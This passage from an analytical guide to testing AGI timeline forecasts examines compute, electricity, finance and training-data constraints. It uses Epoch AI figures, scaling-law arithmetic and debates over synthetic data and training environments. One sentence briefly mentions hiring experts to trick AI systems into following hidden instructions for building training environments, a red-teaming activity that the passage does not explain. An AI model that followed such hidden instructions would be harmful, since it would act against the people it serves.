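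The chip calculation depends heavily on one developer using a larger fraction of the world's supply. Epoch put the requirement at almost 20 million H100-equivalents. It assumed that one developer could get about 20% of the supply, so the world would need about 100 million. At the beginning of 2024 there were between 1.5 and 3.5 million, of which Meta's 16,000 were about 0.6%. Going from 16,000 to 20 million is a 1,250-fold increase, of which about 40-fold would come from growth in the world's supply and about 30-fold from the larger fraction. Developers can't repeat the 30-fold increase after 2030, because 30 times a 20% share is six times as many chips as would exist.

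### Chips sold since 2024

Manufacturers have increased supply faster than the study required. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a page that collects its findings up to November 2026. In 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, it grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia began to record sales of its next generation of chips. In January 2026, Epoch AI gave a rate of 3.3-fold a year, but that was for total capacity since 2022, which included the surge of 2023. An analyst testing a forecast for 2030 should use the 2.5-fold rate.

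Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, triple the total a year earlier. This means they sold about 13 million in 2025. If sales grow 2.5-fold each year and old chips stay in use, the total will reach about 53 million at the end of 2026 and 137 million at the end of 2027. It would pass the 100 million required in Epoch's study in the second half of 2027, more than two years early.

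The same figures can test a forecaster's assumption. The *Compute Forecast* supplement to the AI Futures Project's AI 2027 scenario assumes that the world's stock grows 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. At that rate, the stock would have reached about 18 million at the end of 2025. The estimate of 20 million is slightly higher, so the assumption has held up so far.

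Making more AI chips depends mainly on memory and packaging. Each chip combines a processor with high-bandwidth memory, which feeds it data quickly, and manufacturers need special equipment to package the two together. In 2024, Epoch AI expected memory and packaging to limit production, since memory makers had nearly sold out until 2026. It later found that both had been bottlenecks in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, memory's share of the cost of a chip's components rose from 52% at the beginning of 2024 to 63%. The rise is consistent with a shortage, though designers may also be putting more memory in each chip.

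The supply of processors has more room to grow. TSMC, Nvidia's main manufacturer, would have needed only about 5% of its capacity for that type of processor to make two million H100s, the high estimate for 2024. Epoch calculated that if TSMC made nothing but AI chips on its most advanced production lines until 2030, the largest possible training run would be about ten times larger. Phone and laptop makers would lose access to those lines, but Epoch thought AI companies might be able to outbid them.

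### Electricity and building time

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that AI uses tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York State's power use. OpenAI had 1.9 GW for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the same ratio gives a little over 20 GW for the world's 20 million. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and chips do 28% more work per watt each year, as they did between 2010 and 2024, power use will nearly double annually, reaching about 80 GW at the end of 2027, 160 GW at the end of 2028 and over 300 GW at the end of 2029.

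On these figures, if half of the world's AI capacity is in the United States, as Epoch AI has assumed, American AI data centres would need about 80 GW at the end of 2028 and pass 100 GW in 2029. In its 2024 study, Epoch thought that building more than about 100 GW for data centres would take an unprecedented effort. Electricity might therefore begin to limit 2.5-fold growth around 2029. This is a rough estimate, but because demand nearly doubles each year, a twofold error would move the date by only about a year.

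The cost of electricity is unlikely to stop developers. A gas-fired power station costs $900 to $2,500 per kilowatt, depending on whether it captures its carbon emissions, while the H100s that use a kilowatt cost about $17,000. Developers would pay a lot for power rather than leave such expensive chips idle. Waiting for power is a bigger problem. Companies can build gas and solar plants in under two years, but transformers can take two years to arrive, connecting a new plant to the American grid has recently taken about five years, and transmission lines take about ten years to build.

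In April 2025, Epoch's researchers projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 GW of power, as PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports. They considered power the likely constraint, but by December they were arguing that it was less of a bottleneck than most people thought. Developers can avoid part of the wait for power by building their own plants next to data centres or by spreading a training run over several sites. Google reportedly trained Gemini Ultra across more than one data centre. Epoch calculated that even an 11,000-kilometre loop of cable would delay each model update by only about a tenth of a second, which is short enough for the largest runs it considered.

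OpenAI's plans also make the 6 GW run look more achievable than it did in 2024. The company expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW and a third goes to training, OpenAI would have 4 GW for one run, three years before the date Epoch was testing.

The growth of the largest data centre is one measure of construction speed. Between August 2024 and May 2026, the record for computing power at one site doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. The estimate is based on only ten record-holders, and when the researchers allowed for errors in the data, the rate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year. Colossus 1 in Memphis took the record in September 2024 with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and by May 2026 Meta's Prometheus had 760,000.

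Epoch uses satellite images and building permits, so it can also forecast data center capacity. It expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026 and no site to be much larger until the second half of 2027. Several bigger sites should then open within months of each other, including Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million by January 2028. The largest site's capacity could therefore stay almost unchanged for over a year because of construction schedules, and an analyst who looked only at that year would mistake the gap for a stall. Still, the earlier trend leads to about 5.3 million by January 2028, so Hyperion would fall somewhat below it.

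Growth at this speed becomes harder to sustain when building takes longer. Epoch found in November 2025 that companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in two years or less. On the recent trend, the record grows elevenfold in two years, so a company that wants to hold it two years from now must commit now to a site eleven times larger than any in operation. If building took three years, the site would have to be 36 times larger. Epoch's Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued in 2025 that growth in compute would slow because of increasing lead times. As an example of the commitments involved, OpenAI's Stargate project had 0.3 GW in operation in April 2026 and plans for more than 9 GW by 2029.

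### Training, experiments and inference

Developers also need chips for experiments and inference, so they can use only some of their compute for training. The 2024 study assumed that 80% of a developer's compute could go to training. This figure assumes that inference this year takes about as much compute as training did last year. If training compute quadruples over the year, training uses four times as much compute as inference, or 80% of the total. But the calculation does not count experiments separately.

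Experiments use a large share of AI compute. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that AI's power use was split roughly equally between training, experiments and inference. OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found that final training runs made up only a small share of that spending at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. Spending slightly overstates the difference in computation between experiments and final runs, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, while researchers fix errors or prepare the next test.

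If a developer can give its largest training run only a third of its compute instead of 80%, that run is 2.4 times smaller. At fourfold annual growth, this delays the developer by less than eight months. The share of compute given to training therefore matters less than the growth rates, unless that share keeps falling.

A developer that wants a very large model can also move chips from other work to training for a few months. In December 2025, Epoch calculated that the largest data centre could complete more than 20 GPT-4-sized training runs a month. Over six months, that would amount to about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, several times what fourfold growth since 2024 would have required by then. OpenAI nevertheless used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because it focused on the later stages of training a smaller model. Smaller training runs than expected are therefore weak evidence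 of a chip shortage.

Inference is now competing harder for chips. In May 2026, Epoch's Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, and asked whether a "compute crunch" was coming. The hourly price of an AI chip had already risen about 30% that year. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that chips and software have become more efficient, but use has risen even faster, so record investment isn't buying enough compute to meet demand. An expert interviewed for Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* also attributes chatbot usage limits to rising use, because a customer on a flat monthly fee who uses a chatbot ten times as much costs the company roughly ten times as much.

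Counting chips makes the crunch look worse than it is. Epoch found in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Inference, or running models for customers, competes with training for chips, but it also brings in money to buy more. A forecaster who assumes that a crunch will slow training must therefore explain why developers would let inference take chips permanently without using the income to expand.

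### How long developers can outgrow the rest of the world

The growth rates in this table measure different things, and the differences between them matter more for a forecast than any one rate.

| What is growing | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in leading training runs | 4- to 5-fold | Since 2010 |
| OpenAI's total compute | 4-fold | 2023–2025 |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4-fold | 2023–2026 |
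| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3-fold | To 2026 |
| Largest single data centre | 3.3-fold | 2024–2026 |
| Computing power of chips sold worldwide | 2.5-fold | Since 2024 |

The first rate comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) and the others from Epoch's pages on companies, data centres and chip sales. The leading developers' compute is growing faster than the world's supply of chips, which is possible only if they take a larger share of that supply.

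At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Anthropic over 1 million, and xAI between 600,000 and 700,000. Epoch estimates that the three companies together had between 20% and 30% of the computing power then in operation. Adding the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta probably brings the total to just under half. The rest runs other companies' language models, social media recommendation systems, image generators and scientific software, among other things.

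Suppose the three developers had 25% and their compute keeps growing fourfold a year while the world's grows 2.5-fold. Each year, their share increases by a factor of 4 / 2.5 = 1.6. It reaches 100% after *t* years, when 0.25 × 1.6^*t* = 1, so:

*t* = ln 4 / ln 1.6 ≈ 2.9 years

In a projection that starts at the end of 2025, they would be using every AI chip in the world by late 2028. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world's chip supply.

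| Starting share | Developers' growth | World's growth | Years until 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4-fold | 2.5-fold | 2.9 |
| 45% (all five developers) | 4-fold | 2.5-fold | 1.7 |
| 25% | 4-fold | 3-fold | 4.8 |
| 25% | 3-fold | 2.5-fold | 7.6 |

This example assumes that both growth rates stay constant and treats the three companies as one. It also assumes they can get every chip, even though Google and Meta need many of their own and governments restrict where some can go. If the three companies could never get more than 80% of the chips, they would reach their limit after two and a half years. They would reach it later if manufacturers responded to the extra demand by expanding faster, which the example assumes they don't. Epoch's own illustration starts with OpenAI and Anthropic using 20% of the world's compute, which triples each year, and they reach about 80% within five years.

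This is already happening in the market for rented chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 from xAI for up to $15 billion a year. The deal gave Anthropic more compute and left xAI with less for itself, without adding to the world's total.

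When the developers run out of chips to take from others, their growth should slow from fourfold to 2.5-fold. Epoch stresses that this would not halt development, since companies can keep training new models with the compute they have. The slowdown matters for forecasts because it would begin around 2029, within the period many of them cover.

### Whether spending can keep growing after 2030

Even 2.5-fold growth depends on spending rising much faster than the economy. The hyperscalers, the largest cloud computing companies, have been increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year, while AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective. Epoch expects total world investment in AI chips and data centres to reach perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, almost 1% of world economic output. If it then grew by 70% a year, it would reach $4.9 trillion in 2030 and $14 trillion in 2032, more than a tenth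 of current world output. Once developers can no longer take chips from others, sustaining fourfold growth would require spending to more than double each year, reaching at least $8 trillion in 2030.

Companies can't pay for this from their present earnings. Epoch calculated in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of the year. From then on, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use their savings to keep up the pace. Epoch estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the cost as high as $50 billion. The Information combines such figures with a projection by the consultancy McKinsey that data centres will need 156 GW by 2030, to reach a total of nearly $7 trillion. In an article about a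 panel of executives from cloud companies, which themselves need to raise large sums, it describes capital as the main bottleneck.

If companies' spending stopped rising, compute would still grow for years, because chips keep getting cheaper and the same money would buy more computing power each year. When the world's stock of compute grows 2.5-fold a year, three-fifths of all chips are less than a year old. If spending then levelled off, the stock would grow 1.8-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third, then gradually approach 1.3-fold a year. Retiring old chips would make growth slower. How much the slowdown in compute growth delays a forecast depends on when it begins.

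For example, a forecast might require the leading developers to have a thousand times the compute they had at the end of 2025. In the slower cases below, their compute grows fourfold a year until the end of 2028, then only as fast as the world's compute.

| What happens to the world's compute from 2029 | When developers reach a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|
| Developers' fourfold growth somehow continues | End of 2030 |
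| World's compute grows 2.5-fold a year | End of 2031 |
| 2.5-fold until the end of 2030, then flat spending | Autumn 2032 |
| Flat spending from the beginning of 2029 | Early 2036 |

Running out of other companies' chips sets this forecast back by one year, while an end to spending growth in 2029 sets it back by five. Finance is therefore the most important constraint to get right when forecasting dates after about 2030. It is also the hardest to project, because it depends on what investors believe. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for growth to depart from its trend before then.

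The usual reply is that AI will earn enough to pay for its own expansion. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly close to $45 billion by May. In the third quarter, the company was spending about $40 billion a year on compute, up from $433 million in 2023. Its revenue had therefore kept pace with a roughly ninetyfold increase in compute spending. In August, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as a test case and concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth.

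This is good evidence for the next year or two but much weaker evidence for 2030, because one company can go from $9 billion to $45 billion by taking a small part of what businesses already spend on software and staff. To cover $4.9 trillion of investment a year, the industry would need revenue equal to about 8% of the world's wages, which Epoch puts at about $60 trillion a year. Epoch argued in a 2024 study that investing trillions would make sense if AI could replace human labour, since even a fraction of those wages would repay the investment. But that would require AI to be doing a substantial part of the world's work by around 2030.

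A forecaster who expects AGI in 2035 and assumes rapid growth in compute until then is also predicting that, several years earlier, much weaker systems will earn trillions of dollars a year, because the growth in compute depends on that revenue. Some forecasters would accept this, but they should state it as an assumption.

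## Testing data: human text, synthetic data and training environments

More chips won't help a developer much without new data to train on. For pretraining, an analyst can test fairly directly whether data will run short, by estimating how much text people have written and comparing it with what the largest models will need. Reinforcement learning is harder to test because it uses training environments, and nobody has a comparable count of those. Even the text estimates need care, because Epoch's researchers once expected high-quality text to run out in about 2024, and it didn't.

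### The scaling law and its floor

The best-known scaling law comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted this formula to the results:

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^*α* + *B* / *D*^*β*

*L* is the loss, the model's average error when it predicts the next token. *N* is the number of parameters in the model, and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. *E* is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. *A* and *α* determine how fast the error falls as the model grows, and *B* and *β* do the same for text. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the results from a published chart and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their corrected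 values are *E* = 1.817, *A* = 482, *α* = 0.348, *B* = 2,085 and *β* = 0.366.

If a developer keeps enlarging the model while *D* stays fixed, *A* / *N*^*α* shrinks towards zero but *B* / *D*^*β* doesn't change. So the model's error can't fall below *E* + *B* / *D*^*β*.

Epoch estimates that there are 300 trillion tokens of usable public text. With that much data, *B* / *D*^*β* is about 0.0106. The table starts from a model trained on all of that text, with 20 tokens per parameter, and gives the error above *E* as compute increases.

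| Compute | Text fixed at 300 trillion tokens | Text grows with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | 0.0232 | 0.0232 |
| 10 times | 0.0162 | 0.0154 |
| 100 times | 0.0131 | 0.0102 |
| 10,000 times | 0.0111 | 0.0045 |
| Unlimited | 0.0106 | 0 |

The first tenfold increase in compute helps almost as much with fixed text as with growing text. After a 10,000-fold increase, the developer with fixed text has an error about two and a half times as high as the developer with growing text, and can gain almost nothing more from a larger model. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (2024) describes a similar calculation. In total, enlarging the model on fixed text can help about as much as a hundredfold increase in compute with matching growth in text.

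This matters most for the Direct Approach, which forecasts AGI from the error above *E*. In the earlier example, a judge had to read ten times as much of a model's writing when this error fell from 0.01 to 0.001. With 300 trillion tokens, Epoch's estimate of the stock, even an infinitely large model would stay just above 0.01. Reaching 0.001 would take about 190 quadrillion tokens, more than 600 times as many.

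These figures extrapolate the formula far beyond Hoffmann's models, which had at most about 16 billion parameters and were trained on at most about 500 billion tokens. With his original constants, *B* / *D*^*β* would be three times as large. The formula also predicts error on ordinary text, which is an imperfect guide to what a model can do.

### How much text a forecast needs

Training takes about six calculations per parameter per token, so compute is roughly *C* = 6*ND*. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can afford a larger model only by training it on less text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) sets out how to find the best balance. Replacing *D* with *C* / (6*N*) in the scaling law leaves *N* as the only unknown, and the error is lowest where:

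*αA* / *N*^*α* = *βB* / *D*^*β*

Solving for *D* shows that the best amount of text grows in proportion to *C*^(*α* / (*α* + *β*)). Since *α* and *β* are nearly equal, this is roughly the square root of compute. A developer with 10,000 times the compute therefore needs about 100 times the tokens, for a model with about 100 times the parameters. The exact values of *α* and *β* from Besiroglu and colleagues give 89 times the tokens.

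DeepMind tested the rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, which was four times larger but had trained on a quarter as much text with similar compute. Chinchilla had 20 tokens for each parameter, and this ratio turns the rule into a formula for the text a training run needs:

*D* = √(20*C* / 6)

Under this rule, the largest training runs of 2024, at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, need 13 trillion tokens. If compute quadruples each year, the text requirement doubles each year, passing 100 trillion tokens in 2027, 200 trillion in 2028 and 400 trillion in 2029. The 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run that Epoch considered for 2030 would need about 820 trillion. If a forecast depends on fourfold annual growth until 2035, the largest run that year would need 26 quadrillion tokens, nearly 90 times Epoch's estimate of the stock.

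Developers often use more than 20 tokens of text per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio gives the lowest error only for a fixed training budget. A smaller model trained on more text is slightly worse for the same training compute but much cheaper to run. Meta used about ten times the recommended ratio for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. For the same compute, that takes √10, or about 3.2, times as much text. A developer short of text could return to the lower ratio and accept higher running costs, so an analyst shouldn't treat all the text developers now use as necessary.

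### How the estimate of the stock changed

In *Will we run out of data?*, the first version of the study behind Epoch AI's article, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) estimated that there were about 9 trillion words, or 11 trillion tokens, of high-quality text. They included books, scientific papers, news, public code and carefully selected web pages. This stock was growing by 4% to 5% a year, while training datasets had been doubling every 16 months. They expected developers to use all of it before 2026, most likely in 2024, but thought lower-quality text would last until at least 2030.

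In 2024, Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than an earlier central estimate for all high-quality text. That estimate was too low because it defined usable text too narrowly. Researchers had since found that well-filtered web pages could train better models than curated collections of books and papers, which raised the estimate fivefold. They also found that models could train on the same text several times with little loss, which raised it by a further factor of two to five.

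Together, these changes raise the estimate from 10 trillion tokens to between 100 and 250 trillion. The 2024 version of the study gives 300 trillion, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues now expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median. Although the estimate had grown about thirtyfold, the date had moved by only four years. The remaining uncertainty also has a modest effect on the date. If the text requirement doubles every year, a stock of 1,000 trillion tokens would last just over three years longer than one of 100 trillion.

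The earliest year in that range has now arrived, but outsiders can't tell how much of the stock developers have used, because several leading companies don't publish the size of their datasets. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, thinks limits on text have already reduced the gains from larger pretraining runs. It believes progress in 2025 was slower than it would have been with more high-quality text, but that new methods, especially reinforcement learning, kept up the overall pace. This view is consistent with both the reports in late 2024 that progress had stalled and the continued progress that followed.

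The shift to reinforcement learning also postpones the shortage, because the formula for *D* applies only to pretraining compute. If developers use three-quarters of their training compute for reinforcement learning, pretraining on the remaining quarter needs half as much text. At the growth rates above, this delays the shortage by a year.

### Making the same text go further

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out what repeated text is worth. One model with 8.7 billion parameters went through 44 billion tokens four times. Its error was only 0.5% higher than that of the same model trained once on 178 billion different tokens. The benefit of repetition gradually fades, and they described this with a formula for effective data, *D*′:

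*D*′ = *U* + *UR*\*(1 − e^(−*R* / *R*\*))

*U* is the number of unique tokens, *R* is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and *R*\* is a constant estimated at about 15. Training on a dataset for four passes is equivalent to training for one pass on 3.7 times as much fresh text. For 16 passes the multiple is about 10.5, and it never exceeds 16 however many passes are made. Epoch AI's 300 trillion tokens already include a gain from repetition, so multiplying that figure by four would count the gain twice.

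Too much repetition can even make a model worse at predicting new text, because it memorises its training data. The formula for *D*′ doesn't account for this. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens, with no limit on compute. With standard methods, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They fixed this by raising weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero and so discourages memorising, to about 30 times its usual value. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions (ensembling). They estimated that the standard method would need about five times as much text to match the two changes combined. Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but they were able to train one small model to imitate an ensemble of eight and keep 83% of the benefit.

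Later studies suggest that a shortage of text does more harm than the scaling law implies, but that better methods can reduce the harm. Under the scaling law, a shortage adds the same error whatever the size of the model, but Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* that it adds more error to larger models. Hiding random words during training helped about as much as having 1.3 times the text.

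In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) showed that an earlier recipe for training on repeated text stopped improving at about 10¹⁹ FLOP and then got worse with more compute. They kept the error falling beyond that point by adjusting the settings for each model size and adding ensembles.

All three groups worked mainly with a few hundred million tokens or fewer, while Llama 3 used tens of thousands of times as many. Kim and colleagues predict from their trends that the gains will persist at larger scales. Some direct evidence comes from further training on mathematical text, where their method did better with 4 billion tokens than the usual one did with 73 billion, though this is still far from the scale of a leading model.

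If a developer's need for text doubles each year, a method that multiplies the effective supply of text by *k* postpones the shortage by log₂ *k* years. This lets us compare methods by how many years they add.

| Method | Equivalent increase in text | Delay | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating text | 2- to 5-fold | 1–2.3 years | Already in the 300 trillion estimate |
| Stronger weight decay and ensembles | 5.2-fold | 2.4 years | Measured mainly on small datasets |
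| Hiding random words | 1.3-fold | 5 months | Measured only on small datasets |
| Mixing in computer code | 2-fold | 1 year | Developers already use code |
| Selecting better documents | 1.2-fold in one study | 3 months | Works best on poor-quality text |
| Private messages and closed platforms | 3-fold | 1.6 years | Privacy, quality and access |

The total delay isn't simply the sum of these delays, because some of the methods overlap. Ensembles, for example, already use repeated text. The figures for code come from Muennighoff and colleagues, who found that mixing Python code into the training text helped even on tasks involving only ordinary language. According to Villalobos and colleagues, private text would triple the raw stock to about 3 quadrillion tokens, but they doubt that developers will use much of it, because people wrote it without expecting anyone to train AI on it and because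 rival companies control it.

Epoch AI also concluded that existing images and video would not be enough to prevent a shortage, because it counts an image or a second of video as only about 30 tokens. Scientific databases are much larger, but it is unclear how much a language model would learn from a trillion letters of DNA. Paying people to write is too expensive. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

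### Synthetic data and model collapse

AI systems can write far more cheaply than people. In 2024, OpenAI's models reportedly generated 100 billion words a day. That is about 46 trillion tokens a year, or roughly a seventh of Epoch's estimate for all usable public text. Whether this text helps train new models depends on what they can learn from an older model's output.

The best-known warning about synthetic data is model collapse. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments by Ilia Shumailov's group in which each model trained on the previous model's output, and the writing became more uniform and less realistic. To see why, suppose one document in a million mentions a certain rare disease, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a million documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. If none does, the next model has no example to learn from,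 and neither will any later model.

Developers can largely avoid model collapse by keeping human text in the training data, so that the rare cases remain available in every round. Using more varied synthetic data also helps. Model collapse is therefore mainly a reason not to train repeatedly on unchecked model output. But avoiding collapse doesn't make synthetic text as valuable as human text. Villalobos and colleagues also cite studies in which adding synthetic data brought diminishing or negative returns, and Forethought notes that purely synthetic data often does worse than a mixture.

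Synthetic data is more promising when developers can check it. Suppose a model solves a difficult mathematics problem in 5% of its attempts. In 100 attempts, it has a 99.4% chance of producing at least one correct solution. A program that checks the answers can find that solution, and the developer can use it to train a model that succeeds more often. Without the check, a solution chosen at random is wrong 95% of the time. The method uses compute to produce data that is better than the model's usual output, and it needs about 20 attempts on average for each solution kept.

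DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in four hours by playing against itself and learning from the results. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, suggests that language models could improve through a similar cycle. A model would use extra compute to produce better answers than it normally gives, and the next model would learn to give them without the extra compute.

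This makes data partly a matter of compute. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports guesses that data generation takes about 20% of AI companies' compute. If developers took that 20% from training, fourfold annual growth in compute would make up for it in two months. A shortage of human text is therefore unlikely to cause a stall in mathematics, programming and games. The harder cases are fields with no quick way to check an answer.

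### Counting training environments

Developers now spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside companies, much of it on tasks and demonstrations from experts. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as examples. Mercor, which recruits experts for such work, reportedly had revenue of about $2 billion a year by mid-2026. Forethought warns that this revenue overstates how much expert work reaches the leading models, because it includes Mercor's margin, payments for less skilled work and sales to other customers. The startup Mechanize turns existing software into training environments by asking an AI to reproduce it.

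To test these supplies, an analyst needs to count the varied, reliably scored tasks for each kind of work that the forecast expects AI to do. Counting tokens isn't a substitute, because a model may learn less from a thousand nearly identical programming exercises than from ten varied ones, and it can learn the wrong behaviour from an environment with a faulty scoring method. No one has published a count of such tasks for the whole economy.

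The same recordings also provide fewer examples of longer tasks. Forethought imagines 1,000 people in each job recording their screens and surroundings for four months, which would provide about 300 years of experience per job, or about 670,000 working hours. This would contain 8 million examples of five-minute tasks but only 4,000 examples of month-long ones. A forecaster who extrapolates time horizons to a month is therefore predicting success on tasks with 2,000 times fewer examples than five-minute tasks.

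The cost would not be prohibitive. At $150 an hour, far more than most people earn, the recordings would cost $100 million per job, or $100 billion for 1,000 jobs. That is less than the largest technology companies spend on data centres in a year. The time needed to collect the data and make it usable is a more serious problem.

### The dispute over work that is hard to score

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues in Transformer (2026) that this will take years. He says that even AI research consists of many skills that people learn through experience, such as choosing promising experiments and coordinating dozens of projects. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads, or depends on studies that nobody has done yet. Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and explaining their work. He expects that gathering enough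 recordings would take months, that the first attempt to train on them would fail, and that such delays would add up to several years.

Peter McIntyre's company, Trajectory Labs, builds environments for leading AI developers. He says it needs experts who can trick AI systems into following hidden instructions, but there are already very few good ones to hire. Recordings of experts at work are too unstructured for current training methods, and he says that anyone who expands too quickly will "just produce slop".

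Synthetic data doesn't easily solve a shortage of data on messy work, since a model that doesn't understand such work can't write realistic examples of it. Sceptics point to self-driving cars, which have taken decades to develop despite using some of the same methods as AlphaZero. The comparison is weaker for office work, where a failed attempt rarely endangers anyone and developers can try again sooner.

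Forethought examines four versions of the objection and finds none strong enough to stop an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster.

- **AI would need millions of examples of every job.** Forethought replies that AI researchers would first develop a method that learns from as few examples as people do. A trained model often fails at new tasks, but learning methods transfer well. AlphaZero's method worked for both chess and Go, and the transformer, designed for text, also works for images and sound.
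- **Training data can't keep growing exponentially.** Better software, in Forethought's view, means getting the same ability from less compute and data, and researchers can reuse the same data in each experiment.
- **Once AI surpasses human experts, they can't provide better examples.** AI would have to create better data itself, which is harder. Forethought expects this to slow every later step by a similar proportion. If two steps would have taken four months and one month, they might take six months and six weeks instead, so progress would still accelerate.
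- **Nobody has written about methods that AI has only just invented.** Today's models know the transformer from millions of articles and programs, and a new invention would have none. AI would have to write its own teaching material, which again causes delay but not a halt.

These replies are mostly about what happens after AI can do AI research as well as people. The reply about jobs, in particular, depends on AI having already invented a much better way to learn. For testing whether progress could stall before AGI, the four replies matter less than Forethought's concession that a lack of data might significantly delay when AI can automate its own research, because examples of good research judgement are scarce and skills from reinforcement learning still carry over poorly.

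A reader commenting under the article goes further, suggesting that an explosion might be impossible until AI learns about as efficiently as people do, because a researcher working on new problems has to develop good judgement from few examples. Forethought expects the explosion to produce the better learning method, but if the reader is right, the method would have to come first.

Genewein and colleagues call data "a friction but not a fundamental blocker" in a world that already has AGI, where progress comes mainly from more compute and larger models. They say that generating data at a matching pace "may be possible", but they don't claim that data can't prevent AGI from arriving. They list scoring general abilities as a separate bottleneck and warn that AI improvement could stall without a good way to do it. An analyst who treats hard-to-score work as a data problem should therefore consider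 both their assessment of data and their much less reassuring assessment of scoring.

### What evidence would decide it

The most direct test is to train a model only on tasks that a computer can score, then measure how much it improves at work that wasn't in any of its training environments. Forethought suggests a similar test for learning methods, such as developing one on mathematics and programming, then trying it on specialist accounting software or a government computer system. If the gains carry over, developers won't need to collect separate data for every job. If the gains on unfamiliar work remain small as developers add more computer-scored tasks, Reed's view becomes much more likely.

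Researchers could also track how many expert examples a model needs to reach a given level of reliability in a new job. Forethought's argument depends on this number falling to human levels. Current language models train on roughly 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. A tenfold reduction every year would close that gap in about five or six years, while a twofold reduction every year would take 17 to 20. Forethought admits it is unclear how much language models have improved in this respect. Repeating Kim and colleagues' experiments with trillions of tokens would partly answer this.

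Comparing the pace of progress across fields provides weaker evidence, but it is easier to get. Hobbs and colleagues' comparison of mathematics and driving showed that the pace already varies widely. If developers spend much more on expert data for law or management and progress there remains slow, a shortage of money doesn't explain it. Analysts can also look for the slowdown that Forethought predicts in fields where the training examples are already close to the best that human experts can produce. Forethought says that if progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

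A shortage of text would mainly affect forecasts that depend on rapid growth in pretraining after about 2028, while slow collection of expert data is a greater problem for the earliest forecasts. If each attempt to collect this data takes months and the first ones fail, an AI that replaces all of a company's researchers in 2027 would have to learn mostly from data that developers already have or are collecting now. A forecast for 2035 leaves time for several failed attempts.

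## Testing algorithms: steady efficiency gains and missing ideas

Better algorithms, such as ensembles or methods that learn from fewer examples, could ease a data shortage, but most forecasts depend on them for much more. These forecasts assume that efficiency will keep improving at about its past rate and, usually implicitly, that improving present methods will be enough to reach AGI. The two assumptions need separate tests, because efficiency could triple every year while AI systems still couldn't learn a new job the way a person does.

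### Measuring efficiency

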